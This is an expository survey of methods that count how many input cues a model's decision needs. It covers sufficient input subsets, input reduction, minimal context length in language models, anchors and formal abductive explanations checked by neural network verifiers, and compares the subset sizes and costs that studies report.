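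Bilodeau and colleagues recommend first defining the question precisely, then answering it by running the model many times on altered inputs. They find that this direct approach can outperform more complex attribution methods for questions such as whether the output responds to a particular cue.

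## The smallest part of the input that reproduces the decision

A more direct way to count cues is to find a small subset of the input that is enough to reproduce the decision. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2019) describes a search for such subsets, called sufficient input subsets. The search needs only the model's output on altered copies of the input, so it uses no gradients and works on any model.

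### The search step by step

The investigator expresses the decision as a number, usually the probability the network gives its predicted label, and sets a confidence threshold. A set of cues is sufficient if the number stays at or above the threshold when the investigator masks every other cue by setting it to its average value.

1. Try masking each remaining cue, find the one whose masking leaves the output highest, and mask it permanently. Repeat until every cue is masked, and record the order.
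2. Restore the cues in reverse order, starting with the last one masked, until the output reaches the threshold. The restored cues form a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset in the original input and repeat steps 1 and 2 on the other cues. This gives another subset that shares no cue with the one before.
4. Stop when the cues that are left no longer reach the threshold together.

Suppose the output is the sum of the contributions 8, 4, 2, 1 and 1, a masked cue contributes 0, and the threshold is 7. The search masks the cues one at a time, from smallest to largest contribution. Restoring the cue worth 8 is enough to pass the threshold, so the first subset contains only that cue. The other four cues add up to 8, which also passes the threshold, so the search runs again on them and returns the cues worth 4, 2 and 1. The remaining cue contributes only 1, so the search ends with one subset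 of one cue and one of three.

The size of a subset depends on the threshold. In the same example, the first subset has two cues at a threshold of 11, three at 13 and all five at 16. Any report of the size should therefore give the threshold as well as the unit.

Carter and colleagues chose the average word vector as the replacement after testing alternatives on a network that rates beer reviews. Replacing a random word with the average barely changed the rating, with a standard deviation of 0.013, compared with 0.018 for a replacement word drawn from the data. Using zeros or a padding symbol, or deleting the word, changed the rating more, which they took as a sign that these replacements carry information of their own.

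### What the search guarantees

Step 1 removes cues until none are left, even after the output has fallen below the threshold, because the output can recover as more cues are removed. Carter and colleagues show this on a handwritten 9, where a search that stopped at the first drop below the threshold would have returned a larger set of pixels than the full search did.

Removing any single cue from a returned subset provably makes it insufficient. Before the search masked the first cue in that subset, it tried masking each one and chose the cue whose masking lowered the output least. Even that took the output below the threshold, so masking any other cue would have done so too. The proof covers only the removal of one cue at a time. Removing two or more together might still leave a sufficient set that the search never tried, so the subsets are only approximately subset-minimal.

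The search can also miss the smallest sufficient subset. Suppose a model of film reviews takes the higher of two scores, 0.95 if the review contains both "very" and "good", and 0.9 if it contains "superb". The review has all three words and the threshold is 0.8. Masking "superb" leaves the score at 0.95, so the search masks it first and returns "very" and "good". It finds "superb", which is sufficient alone, only in the next round. The smallest subset in the collection is therefore a better estimate of the minimum size than the first one, but it is still only an upper bound.

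Masking all the subsets in the collection takes the output below the threshold, provided some cues remain outside the collection. The search returns nothing only when the fully masked input already reaches the threshold, because the network then makes that decision by default, without needing any cue in the input. For example, if a lender's model rejects the average applicant, many of its rejections would have a count of zero, while its approvals would have a positive count.

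The number of network runs grows with the square of the number of cues. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, have 1,024 pixels. The search tries 1,024 maskings in the first round, 1,023 in the next and so on, so finding one subset takes about 525,000 runs. Graphics processors can run all the maskings in a round at once, but the 1,024 rounds still have to run one after another.

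### Sums, maxima and minima

Carter and colleagues work out what the search returns for several simple functions.

| Function | What the search returns |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | The largest terms in favour of the decision, as many as the threshold requires |
| Maximum over separate groups of cues | One subset for each group that reaches the threshold |
| Minimum over separate groups of cues | A single subset containing every cue in every group |
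| Closeness to a fixed pattern, with the full output as threshold | Every cue that is closer to the pattern than its average value is |

The results for the maximum and the minimum assume that each group reaches the threshold only when all its cues are present. The decision on the film review with "superb" uses a maximum over two groups. A lender that approves an application only if income, debt and payment history each pass their own test uses a minimum, and its subset contains all three cues.

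For the weighted sum, a subset never includes a cue that counts against the decision, however large its weight, or a cue whose value equals its average. The size of a subset measures how much support the decision needs, so it leaves out the opposing evidence that the network also used.

These results don't support reading a small subset as a sign of a simple, noncompensatory rule such as take-the-best. The lender's rule is noncompensatory, since no income is high enough to make up for a failed debt test, but its subset contains every cue. A weighted sum can be compensatory and still have a subset of one cue.

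Suppose a rule chooses between options A and B using three cues with weights 5, 4 and 3, all of which favour A by the same margin. The rule is compensatory, because the second and third cues would together outweigh the first if they favoured B. If a masked cue favours neither option and the threshold is just above zero, each cue alone is enough to choose A, so the search returns three subsets of one cue each. It returns the same three subsets for the weights ½, ¼ and ⅛, which reproduce take-the-best, and for tallying.

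The three rules look alike here because the search removes a cue by setting it to a neutral value. This takes away the cue's support for the decision but never makes the cue favour the other option, and compensation is visible only when weaker cues oppose a stronger one. If the masked cues could favour either option by the same margin, the smallest sufficient subset would have one cue under take-the-best and two under each of the other rules.

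### Subsets of pixels

*Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (Carter, Jain and colleagues, 2020) applied the search to image classifiers. The original procedure was impractical for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, because finding a single subset in an image of 299 by 299 pixels (89,401 in total) would take about four billion runs of the network.

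Their faster version, Batched Gradient SIS, uses the gradient of the output with respect to the mask to rank all remaining pixels in one backward pass, then masks 100 pixels at a time instead of one. This reduces the work to about 900 passes per image, or one to two minutes for a batch of 32. Each subset is still sufficient, because the network's output on the subset alone has to reach the threshold. The subset may be larger than the one from the exact search, since the gradient only approximates the effect of masking a pixel and can be badly wrong where the output has saturated.

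For CIFAR-10, they used the exact search with a 99% confidence threshold on images that the network already classified with at least that confidence. They also tested how accurately each network classified images when given only the 5% of pixels masked last, about 51 pixels per image.

| Network | Mean subset size | Accuracy on whole images | Accuracy on the 5% images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 2.4% (24 pixels) | 92.5% | 92.5% |
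| ResNet18 | 2.5% (26 pixels) | 95.2% | 94.8% |
| VGG16 | 2.2% (22 pixels) | 93.7% | 93.3% |

When the remaining 5% of pixels were chosen at random, accuracy fell to about 10%, which is chance. The networks' confidence was slightly higher on the selected pixels than on whole images. One reason may be that, as in the weighted sum, the search masks opposing evidence early, so what remains can support the label more strongly than the full image does.

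People could not do the same. Four participants classified 100 images at each of three masking levels, and were right 19.2% of the time when they saw 5% of the pixels, 40.0% when they saw 30%, and 68.2% when they saw 50%. People who see whole images are right roughly 94% of the time.

On ImageNet, the Inception v3 network needed on average 9.1% of an image's pixels, or about 8,200, to classify it with 90% confidence. The average varied by class, from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40.0% for English foxhounds. Many of these pixels lay near the image borders. For a photograph of a pizza, the pixels it needed followed the edge of the plate and the table behind it. Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation, which means a classifier finds strong evidence for a class in regions with no meaningful features. Inception v3 is now an old network, but an early vision transformer that they also examined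 showed the same behaviour.

#### How much the pixel counts establish

Overconfidence explains some of why these subsets are so small, at least for the two ResNets, but not most of it. An overconfident network might reach 99% confidence on almost any input, so Carter and colleagues recalibrated each network to make its confidence match its accuracy more closely. The mean subset grew from 2.4% to 2.9% of the image for ResNet20 and from 2.5% to 3.5% for ResNet18. It reached 8.3% for VGG16, but only 23 test images still passed the threshold there, which is too few to conclude much from.

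They also trained new networks on only the 5% images. These networks reached 92.5% to 95.0% accuracy on test images reduced in the same way, compared with 50% to 54% for networks trained and tested on random pixels. The selected pixels therefore contain a pattern that a network can learn and apply to new images, although the selection itself may reveal the label.

The position of the selected pixels is much weaker evidence than their number. For ResNet20, they gathered along the bottom border of the image. Carter and colleagues suspected that ties were the cause. When masking any of several pixels leaves the output equally high, the program's fixed order decides which one it masks first. When they broke ties at random, the selected pixels moved towards the centre. The gradient version again selected pixels near the edges on the same data. An image evidently has many small sufficient subsets,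 and the search procedure influences which of them an investigator sees.

A subset found for one network rarely worked for another. One ResNet18 classified its own 5% images with 94.8% accuracy. On the same images, a second ResNet18 that differed only in its random starting weights reached 25.8%, ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 reached 27.5%. Two networks with nearly the same accuracy on whole images can therefore need different pixels. The count describes the function that one network computes, so an investigator can't treat it as the number of pixels the task requires.

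An ensemble that averages the outputs of five networks had larger subsets than its members and was more accurate. Carter and colleagues conjecture that each member responds to its own signal and that a high average requires several of these signals at once. Randomly deleting a fifth of the pixels during training and testing also enlarged the subsets. It slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary test images and raised it by about six percentage points on corrupted ones.

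### Counting disjoint subsets

An image with one sufficient subset of 25 pixels gets the same count as an image with ten such subsets if an investigator reports only the smallest. But the decisions differ a great deal, because covering one subset leaves nine others in the second image, while in the first it removes the only one the search could find. Camburu argues more generally that a prediction often has several correct explanations in terms of its inputs, and that looking for a single one is a mistake.

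The number of disjoint subsets the search finds varies with the task. It usually returned one or two per beer review in the 2019 experiments, and generally one when the networks predicted whether a protein would bind to a stretch of DNA.

*How many views does your deep neural network use for prediction?* (Kawano, Kutsuna and Sano, 2024) counts the disjoint subsets of an image that each preserve the network's label, with no confidence threshold. To save time, the search divides the image into 16 regions, masks the region that changes the output least, divides what is left into 16 smaller regions, and continues until masking the chosen region would change the label. For one photograph of an Egyptian cat, it found six subsets, including one with the left ear and one with the stripes on the body.

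Kawano and colleagues sorted the 50,000 ImageNet validation images by how many subsets a ResNet-101 had for its prediction, and found that this number tracked accuracy closely.

| Disjoint subsets | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.8% |
| 2 | 80.8% |
| 3 | 86.5% |
| 5 | 90.5% |
| 10 or more | 93.7% |

The relation also held between networks. Across a range of ImageNet classifiers, including transformers, the average number of subsets had a rank correlation of 0.93 with accuracy, higher than three measures based on the network's confidence. Counting the subsets doesn't require the true labels, so this measure of redundancy can help predict which network will be more accurate.

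These results fit an earlier finding by Carter and colleagues that misclassified CIFAR-10 images had smaller subsets than correctly classified ones. The networks were also less confident about the misclassified images, which by itself should have made those subsets larger. By both measures, wrong predictions tended to rest on less evidence. But the two studies used different networks and different images, and neither showed that making a network use more subsets makes it more accurate.

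The absolute number of subsets means little because it depends on how the image is divided. Using four regions instead of 16 produces larger and therefore fewer subsets, while using 32 produces more. The time per image rises from half a second with four regions to 42 seconds with 32. Unlike the 2019 method, the search also stops at the first change of label, so its subsets can contain unnecessary pixels. And because subsets cannot overlap, an early one can use up pixels that two later ones would have needed. Kawano and colleagues found the correlation with accuracy at every setting they tried, so comparing networks at the same setting is safer than relying on any single count.

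### Words that keep the answer

Counts are much smaller for text, because a review has at most a few hundred words, while a photograph has thousands of pixels. In the beer reviews, the median sufficient subset that Carter and colleagues' search found for the aroma rating contained 3.9% of the text, and the largest contained 17%. When they instead restored words in order of their integrated gradients, with the same threshold, the median rose to 7.7% and the maximum to 90%.

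Unlike most explanation methods, an older method called input reduction deletes the words that seem not to matter. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used the gradient to estimate how much the network's confidence would fall without each word. They deleted the least important word, recomputed the estimates, and repeated this as long as the answer stayed the same. To find shorter results, they explored several partly reduced inputs at once.

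They tried it on three tasks. In SQuAD, a network answers a question by picking out a phrase from a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. In VQA, it answers a question about an image. On average, 2.27 words of the question remained for SQuAD, 1.50 words of the second sentence for SNLI, and 2.30 words of the question for VQA. One SQuAD question, "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?", shrank to "did". The network still picked the right phrase, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

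These counts cover only part of the input. The paragraph, the first sentence and the image all stayed intact, and the network may have used any amount of them. A count of one word for the question about Tesla means that the network could do without the rest of the question, perhaps because the paragraph contained an obvious candidate. The answer may still have depended on words in the paragraph.

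Crowd workers' scores on the reduced inputs fell from 81 to 32 on SQuAD, and from 76% to 28% on SNLI pairs where one sentence follows from the other. They also showed little preference between the reduced inputs and versions of the same length made by deleting random words.

Feng and colleagues blame the networks' overconfidence. The training data contains no meaningless fragments, so a network never learns to lower its confidence on them. In another SQuAD question, "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the search deleted "Broncos" first, which made it impossible to tell which team the question was about. The network's confidence hardly changed, and the search went on deleting words from a question that no longer had an answer.

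Further training the networks to be uncertain on the reduced inputs left accuracy on normal inputs almost unchanged, but it raised the average length after reduction from 2.27 to 4.97 words on SQuAD, 1.50 to 2.20 on SNLI and 2.30 to 2.87 on VQA. This is a serious problem for using the length as a count of cues. Two networks can be about equally accurate on ordinary questions and have counts that differ by a factor of two, because the count depends on how a network responds to fragments that would never occur in use.

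The reduced sentences transferred between networks. A second network with a different architecture gave the same answer on 81.3% of 150 reduced SNLI inputs, compared with less than 30% for the CIFAR-10 subsets. Some of the gap arises because SNLI has three possible answers while CIFAR-10 has ten, and because the first sentence of each pair was left intact. SNLI is also known for telltale wording in its second sentences, which lets a network learn the task without the first. Two networks trained on the same data could easily pick up the same words.

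### How far back a language model has to look

A language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from all the text before it. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of that text the prediction requires. It defines the minimal context length as the smallest number ℓ for which the model, given only the last ℓ tokens, assigns the token that actually follows in the document a probability at least 0.2 higher than that of any other token.

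The study tested three open models, LLaMA-3-8B, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B. The shorter texts were Reddit stories, news articles and Wikipedia pages, cut to 1,000 tokens. The longer texts were US government reports, meeting transcripts and book chapters of 6,000 to 7,000 tokens. The study sampled 100 documents from each of these six collections and 100 places in each document, then kept the places where the model, given the full text, predicted the next token correctly and confidently. It then blocked the model's access to everything but the last 32 tokens and lengthened that span step by step until the model made the same prediction again.

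Vakilian and colleagues report in their summary that 75% to 80% of sequences required at most the last 96 tokens, but their detailed discussion puts the share at roughly 80% to 90%. The number of sequences fell approximately as a power of the required length, with an exponent between −2.5 and −2 for the shorter documents and between −2 and −1.5 for the longer ones. At an exponent of −2, a required span of 400 tokens is about a quarter as common as one of 200. The pattern also held for Wikipedia articles in eight languages, medical and mathematical texts, and Python code.

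Two features of the set-up limit what the distribution can show. The shortest span tested was 32 tokens, so a prediction that needs three tokens gets the same value as one that needs 30. For the long documents, the next length tested was 96 tokens. The sample also contains only predictions that the model got right with confidence, so it has too few predictions that depend on distant text if those are harder.

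The result also depends on which output the shortened text must reproduce. In a variant of their test, Vakilian and colleagues used a standard distance measure to compare the model's whole next-token distribution with the one it produces from the full text. With a loose distance limit of 0.2, short spans still dominated, though less strongly. With a limit of 0.1, and with sampling methods that keep several candidate tokens, the required lengths were spread much more evenly, and many of the shorter documents needed nearly all their text. The most probable token can stop changing early while the probabilities of the alternatives still change as more text is added.

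The minimal context length measures the length of a recent span, not the number of cues the model uses. If it is 96 tokens, the model may use 90 of them or three. A prediction that depends on one name last mentioned 3,000 tokens earlier has a minimal context length of about 3,000. The length is an upper limit on the number of tokens that suffice, but this limit is almost uninformative when the span is long.

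Counting the words themselves requires a search within the context. *Rationales for Sequential Predictions* (2021) starts with no words and repeatedly adds the word that most raises the probability of the model's original prediction, until that prediction is again the most probable. This takes little computation when few words suffice, because a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length and most of the inputs tried are very short. Finding m words in a context of t tokens takes about t × m³ operations, compared with t² for a single pass over the full text, so the two are comparable as long as m is no larger than about the cube root of t, which is ten words for 1,000 tokens.

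Building up from an empty input works poorly when two words matter only in combination. If "not" and "bad" each have little effect alone, the search won't favor either one at first and may add several less useful words before it includes both. Carter and colleagues worked backwards from the full input for this reason, since both words are present at the start and the effect of removing either one can be measured immediately.

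## Anchors and subsets with a guarantee

A subset found by masking keeps the decision when the other cues are set to their averages, but the decision may change when those cues take different values. An anchor is a subset that keeps the decision with high probability as the other cues vary, and a formal explanation is a subset that keeps it for every value of the other cues within a stated range.

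### Rules that usually keep the decision

In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) define an anchor as a set of conditions, met by the input, under which the prediction almost always stays the same when the rest of the input changes. One of their models predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, the anchor is a single condition, an education no higher than high school. The model nearly always predicts that people who meet this condition earn $50,000 or less, whatever their other attributes.

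The precision of an anchor c for an input x is

Precision(c) = P(f(z) = f(x)),

where f is the model and z is a random input that meets the conditions in c. Coverage is the share of inputs that meet the conditions. It shows how much of the policy the rule describes, which the length of the anchor doesn't. On the salary data, two short rules with high precision together covered 65% of the inputs.

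*A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2023) gives the example of a 20-word restaurant review that a classifier rates positive. The review calls the selection and the food great, the service "not bad" and the prices fine. The anchor consists of the words "great", "not", "bad" and "fine", so the count for this decision is four if the unit is the word. The anchor's precision is 0.97, meaning that the classifier returns a positive rating for 97% of altered reviews that keep these four words. Its coverage is 0.12, meaning that 12% of the reviews in the collection contain all four.

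Precision depends on how the program generates the other inputs. For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues took a random row from the data and changed only the cues in the anchor. For images, they divided the picture into regions and filled those outside the anchor with parts of another picture. One network still answered "zebra" about 95% of the time when the anchor's regions included neither the head nor all four legs. For questions about an image, they kept the image fixed and generated other questions containing the anchor. For one photograph, a model answered "banana" to about 95% of questions containing the word "What". This count of one word excludes the photograph, as do the counts for questions shortened by input reduction.

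The algorithm searches for the shortest anchor that reaches a target precision, usually 0.95. Short rules tend to have high coverage, and measuring length requires no dataset. Ribeiro and colleagues build the rule one condition at a time, always adding the one that gives the highest precision. They estimate precision from samples and draw more until a statistical bound shows which candidate is best. This greedy search can miss a shorter anchor.

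### What determines the length of an anchor

The standard software for text replaces words outside the anchor with a meaningless token. Lopardo and colleagues prove that its sampling procedure is equivalent to replacing each of these words independently with probability 1/2. The restaurant review has 16 words outside its anchor, so it has 65,536 equally likely versions, and a precision of 0.97 means that the model gives about 2,000 of them a different rating.

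Since about half of the other words remain in each version, they can help preserve the decision. Suppose a classifier rates a review positive if it contains at least three of ten favourable words, and a review contains all ten. With one of them fixed, the rating stays positive if at least two of the other nine remain, which has a probability of 0.980. The anchor therefore has one word, although that word alone would not produce a positive rating. A search that masks all the other words at once would return three words.

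For linear classifiers, which add up a contribution from each word and compare the total with zero, Lopardo and colleagues derive an approximate formula:

Precision ≈ Φ(μ/σ), with μ = b + Σ_fixed cⱼ + ½ Σ_free cⱼ and σ² = ¼ Σ_free cⱼ²

Here b is a constant, cⱼ is the contribution of word j, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Fixed words contribute in full, while free words contribute half on average and add to the spread σ. A precision of 0.95 requires μ to be at least 1.64 times σ. In the ten-word example, each contribution is 1 and b can be set to −2.5. With no word fixed, μ/σ is 1.58, just below the required 1.64. Fixing one word raises it to 2.0, which gives an estimated precision of 0.977, close to the exact 0.980.

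The length of an anchor on a linear classifier thus depends on how far the average altered text is from the decision boundary, relative to the spread. Under a mild condition on b, the best anchor contains only words that favour the decision, added in order of contribution. A word's contribution is its weight times a factor that is larger for words rare in the collection.

Lopardo and colleagues checked this prediction with logistic models trained on three sets of reviews. They compared each anchor with a list of the same number of top-ranked words, and measured overlap as the share of distinct words across the two lists that appear in both.

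| Reviews | All positive predictions | Confidence below 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | 0.69 | 0.82 |
| Yelp | 0.35 | 0.80 |
| IMDB (films) | 0.32 | 0.59 |

The overlap is low when the model is confident because many short anchors reach the target, and the software picks among them more or less at random. The number of words may still be informative in such cases, but the choice of words means little. Neural networks with 3, 10 and 20 layers behaved similarly when the gradient replaced the weight, with average overlaps of 0.45 to 0.76 over all positive predictions.

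#### Repeated words

A word can drop out of an anchor because the text repeats it. Lopardo and colleagues consider a classifier that rates a review positive only if it contains both "very" and "good". For the review "Food is very good!", the anchor contains both words. If "very" occurs five times, all five disappear in only 1 of 32 altered versions. Fixing "good" alone then gives a precision of 31/32, or 0.97, so the anchor contains only "good". With four occurrences, the precision would be 15/16, or 0.94, which is below the target. Runs of the software mostly followed this pattern.

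The classifier still depends on both words, since deleting every "very" reverses the rating. The anchor wrongly omits "very" because the software flips a separate coin for each occurrence of the word. Treating all occurrences as one cue would keep "very" in the anchor.

Anchors can also be too long. Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search with exact precision never includes a word the classifier ignores, but the software sometimes includes such words. So an anchor's length is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of words that affect the decision.

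### Subsets that hold for every value

An abductive explanation is a set of cues whose actual values guarantee the decision, whatever values the other cues take within a stated range. The set must be subset-minimal, meaning that removing any cue from it would break the guarantee. Abductive explanations extend certificates from Boolean functions to real-valued inputs. The name comes from logic, where abduction means reasoning from a result to something that would explain it.

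For a linear model, checking the guarantee takes only arithmetic, as Fernandes and Rocha show in *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026). The worst case sets each free cue to whichever end of its range counts most against the decision. Take the score 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 6x₃ − 1, where each cue lies between 0 and 1 and a score above 0 means approval. An applicant with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0 scores 6. If all three cues are free, the worst score is −7. Fixing x₁ raises it by 4, fixing x₂ by 3 and fixing x₃ by 6. Fixing x₃ alone leaves the worst score at −1, but fixing x₃ and x₁ raises it to 3, so two cues are enough to guarantee approval.

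This subset contains x₃, which adds nothing to the applicant's score and would get an attribution of zero with a baseline of zero. A search that masks cues with zeros would return x₁ alone. The guarantee would fail without x₃ because a high value of x₃ would reverse the approval. Formal explanations therefore include cues that could have opposed the decision as well as cues that support it.

Sorting the cues by how much they raise the worst score, then fixing them in order, starting with the largest increase, until the guarantee holds, always gives a minimum-size subset. The running time grows as n log n for n cues. Fernandes and Rocha applied this method to a logistic model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s using all 784 pixels. The method took 23 milliseconds per image on average, while the anchors software took 258 seconds. The anchors in their experiments were shorter but had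 no guarantee.

Their models can also abstain when the score falls between two thresholds. To guarantee an abstention, a subset has to keep the score between them, and a cue that helps keep it below the upper threshold may do little to keep it above the lower one. Sorting cues by a single number no longer works, so they solve an integer program. This took 167 milliseconds per image, although such programs are hard to solve in the worst case.

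### How a verifier tests one subset

In a deep network, the worst value of one cue depends on the values of the others, so researchers can't find the worst case by treating each cue separately. They instead use a verifier, a program that tries to prove that no input in a given region changes the label. In this region, the chosen cues usually keep their actual values, and each of the others can change by up to a small amount ε. For images, ε is often 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

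*Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the test with a small network. On the input (0, 1, 1), the network scores class 1 at 15 and class 2 at 46, so it predicts class 2. To test whether the second and third cues are sufficient, the verifier fixes both at 1 and lets the first vary between 0 and 1. The first hidden neuron computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃, so its value lies between 3 and 5. The verifier calculates such an interval for every neuron, layer by layer, and finds that the score lies between 15 and 22 for class 1 and between 46 and 55 for class 2. The lower bound for class 2 exceeds the upper bound for class 1, which proves that the two cues are sufficient.

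If the intervals had overlapped, the subset could still have been sufficient, because interval arithmetic treats neurons as if they varied independently and can include combinations of values that never occur together. To show that a subset is insufficient, the verifier has to find a counterexample, an actual input in the region that gets another label. Exact verifiers can determine whether a subset is sufficient for networks built from simple piecewise linear units, but they can take very long. Faster verifiers that rely on bounds sometimes reach no answer, and a search that treats unproved subsets as insufficient then keeps cues it could have freed.

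### Freeing cues one at a time

The standard search starts with every cue fixed, which is trivially sufficient, then frees the cues one at a time in some order, running the verifier after each. If the verifier proves that the label cannot change, the cue stays free. Otherwise, the search fixes it again. One pass is enough because freeing more cues only enlarges the region, which cannot remove a counterexample. With an exact verifier, the result is subset-minimal.

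Cues that are each safe to free alone may not be safe to free together. In the earlier film review, freeing either "good" or "nice" alone doesn't change the verdict, but freeing both can reverse it. A search that tests each cue separately therefore can't safely free all those that pass. It can fix all those that fail at once, because a cue is necessary if freeing it alone produces a counterexample.

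When an input has several subset-minimal subsets, the order in which a search tries to free cues can affect the size of the subset it finds. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three cues, in which the first is sufficient alone and the second and third are sufficient together. A search that starts with the first cue can free it, because the other two guarantee the label, but then has to keep both of them. A search that starts with the second cue can free it and then the third, which leaves only the first. Both results are subset-minimal, but only the single cue is minimum-size.

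The order has a large effect on real images. Bassan and colleagues (2025) compared three orders on an MNIST network with ε = 0.01. Starting with the pixels to which the output was least sensitive left 153 of the 784 pixels fixed on average. An order based on Shapley values left 176, and going from the first pixel to the last left 231. The network and the images were the same each time, so a third of those 231 pixels stayed fixed only because of the order.

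### The cost of a guarantee

For neural networks with piecewise linear units, deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete, and all known algorithms that solve every such problem can take exponential time. Finding a subset-minimal set takes one verifier run per cue. Finding a set guaranteed to have the minimum size is much harder, because the search may have to rule out every smaller combination of cues.

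In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) give the worst-case number of verifier runs for each task. They show that neural additive models, which pass each cue through its own small network and add up the results, avoid the exponential number of runs.

| Task, with n cues | Worst-case work |
|---|---|
| Minimum-size subset, linear model | about n log n steps, no verifier |
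| Subset-minimal set, general network | n verifier runs |
| Minimum-size subset, general network | up to 2ⁿ verifier runs |
| Minimum-size subset, neural additive model | about log n runs on the whole model, after sorting the cues |

For an MNIST image, the second row corresponds to 784 runs and the third to as many as 2⁷⁸⁴. Published counts for image networks are therefore almost always sizes of subset-minimal sets, or of larger sets from a search that stopped early. The smallest subset may have far fewer cues. Even one run is too slow for the largest current models, so the evidence comes from small networks.

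### Sizes found by recent searches

#### Abstraction and refinement

*Explaining, Fast and Slow* speeds up the search by verifying a smaller network. It merges neurons that behave alike and widens the output intervals enough to contain the original network's outputs, so any subset that is sufficient for the smaller network is also sufficient for the original. If the proof fails, the program checks the counterexample on the original network. If it holds there too, the cue being tested must stay fixed. Otherwise, the program splits some merged neurons and tries again.

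In the small example with three cues, the third cue alone is sufficient, but merging all three hidden neurons makes the intervals too wide to prove it. The intervals overlap, running from 4 to 28 for class 1 and from 17 to 59 for class 2. Merging only two of the neurons narrows them to 8 to 22 and 37 to 55, which don't overlap, so the proof succeeds.

The main tests used a network with several layers of 200 neurons for MNIST, and small convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 photographs and GTSRB traffic signs. The table shows the average number of pixels still fixed when time ran out.

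| Images | ε | Time limit | Standard search | With abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (784 pixels) | 0.01 | 100 s | 409 | 204 |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 0.001 | 1,000 s | 449 | 308 |
| GTSRB (1,024 pixels) | 0.01 | 10,000 s | 502 | 231 |

These differences are due to speed, since both searches test the pixels in the same order and would reach the same subset if they finished. Pixels that a search has not yet tested count as fixed. Complete runs with abstraction took 122 seconds per MNIST image, about 20 minutes per CIFAR-10 image and nearly three hours per traffic sign. The standard search took from 1.5 times to more than twice as long.

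#### FAME and VERIX+

FAME frees many pixels at once without relying on a fixed order. It calculates an upper limit on how much freeing each pixel could reduce the predicted label's lead over each other label. Suppose the leads over two other labels are 10 and 20, and three pixels could reduce them by at most (3, 3), (2, 8) and (7, 4). Freeing the first two pixels reduces the leads by at most 5 and 11, so the predicted label stays ahead. Freeing the third as well would raise the first total to 12, which exceeds the lead of 10, so that pixel stays fixed. FAME then recalculates the limits and looks for more pixels to free.

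Boumazouza and colleagues compared FAME with VERIX+, a leading earlier program that frees pixels in an order derived from bounds and uses an exact verifier. Their full procedure runs FAME first and then VERIX+ on the remaining pixels, so both columns of the table contain subset-minimal results.

| Network | ε | VERIX+ alone | FAME, then VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.05 | 280 (13.9 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
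| MNIST, convolutional | 0.05 | 160 (56.7 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| GTSRB, fully connected | 0.01 | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 0.01 | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

The paper describes FAME's subsets as consistently smaller, but they were larger on the fully connected network for traffic signs. All four networks are tiny, and the fully connected ones have two hidden layers of ten neurons each. The averages leave out images whose label cannot change anywhere within the range. The empty set is sufficient for those images, so their count is zero and including them would lower the averages.

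Boumazouza and colleagues also ran FAME on a small residual network for CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, where exact methods ran out of time or memory. One round freed only about 5 of 1,024 pixels, and repeated rounds freed 476 in about 32 minutes. However, the paper gives an average of 241 freed pixels for the complete procedure, so the subsets had about 550 or 780 pixels, depending on which figure is right. Loose bounds may account for much of this size, because they prevent the program from freeing pixels the network doesn't need.

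#### Neural additive models

A neural additive model adds up the contributions of its cues, so the worst value of one cue does not depend on the others. The 2026 algorithm uses a verifier to bound how far each cue's small network could move the score towards the opposite decision, and tightens these bounds until it can rank the cues by this effect. It then fixes the cues with the largest effect first, as in the linear case, and uses binary search to find how many it must fix.

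This makes it possible to compare minimum-size subsets with the subset-minimal ones that the one-at-a-time search returns. The table shows average sizes and times for three tabular datasets.

| Data | Minimum-size | One at a time, least sensitive first | One at a time, lexicographic order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.3 (637 s) | 16.6 (635 s) |
| CREDIT | 3.8 (133 s) | 3.8 (408 s) | 12.4 (474 s) |
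| FICO HELOC (loans) | 5.6 (318 s) | 9.5 (250 s) | 15.6 (146 s) |

On the breast cancer data, the usual search returned four times as many cues as necessary, even when it went through the cues in a sensible order. On the credit data, the same kind of order gave almost the minimum. An investigator who has only a subset-minimal result cannot tell whether it is close to the minimum or much larger. The new algorithm was also faster on two of the three data sets, but slower on the loan data.

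### Why the count depends on the requirement and the range

A subset that guarantees the decision for every value in a range has a precision of 1 for any way of sampling within that range. The smallest anchor therefore cannot be larger than the smallest guaranteed subset, and it is often smaller. In the example with ten favourable words, one fixed word gives a precision of 0.980, two give 0.996 and three give 1. The smallest anchor therefore has one word for a target precision of 0.95, two for 0.99 and three for certainty.

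Random samples rarely contain the combination of values that reverses a decision, whereas a verifier has to rule it out. For additive models, Bassan and colleagues replaced each proof with a test of 1,000 evenly spaced values. The average subset shrank from 3.8 to 2.7 cues on the credit data and from 5.6 to 3.0 on the loan data. When they checked these smaller subsets with a verifier, only 31% and 25%, respectively, were sufficient.

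The 2025 study included a similar check on images. Subsets from the anchors software were sufficient for 25% of MNIST images, 3% of CIFAR-10 images and 17% of traffic signs. For subsets from the masking search, the shares were 22%, 0% and 6%. Most of these subsets failed even though the other pixels could change only very slightly. An anchor's stated precision can still be correct, because a decision can stay the same under 97% of random changes and yet change under a carefully chosen one.

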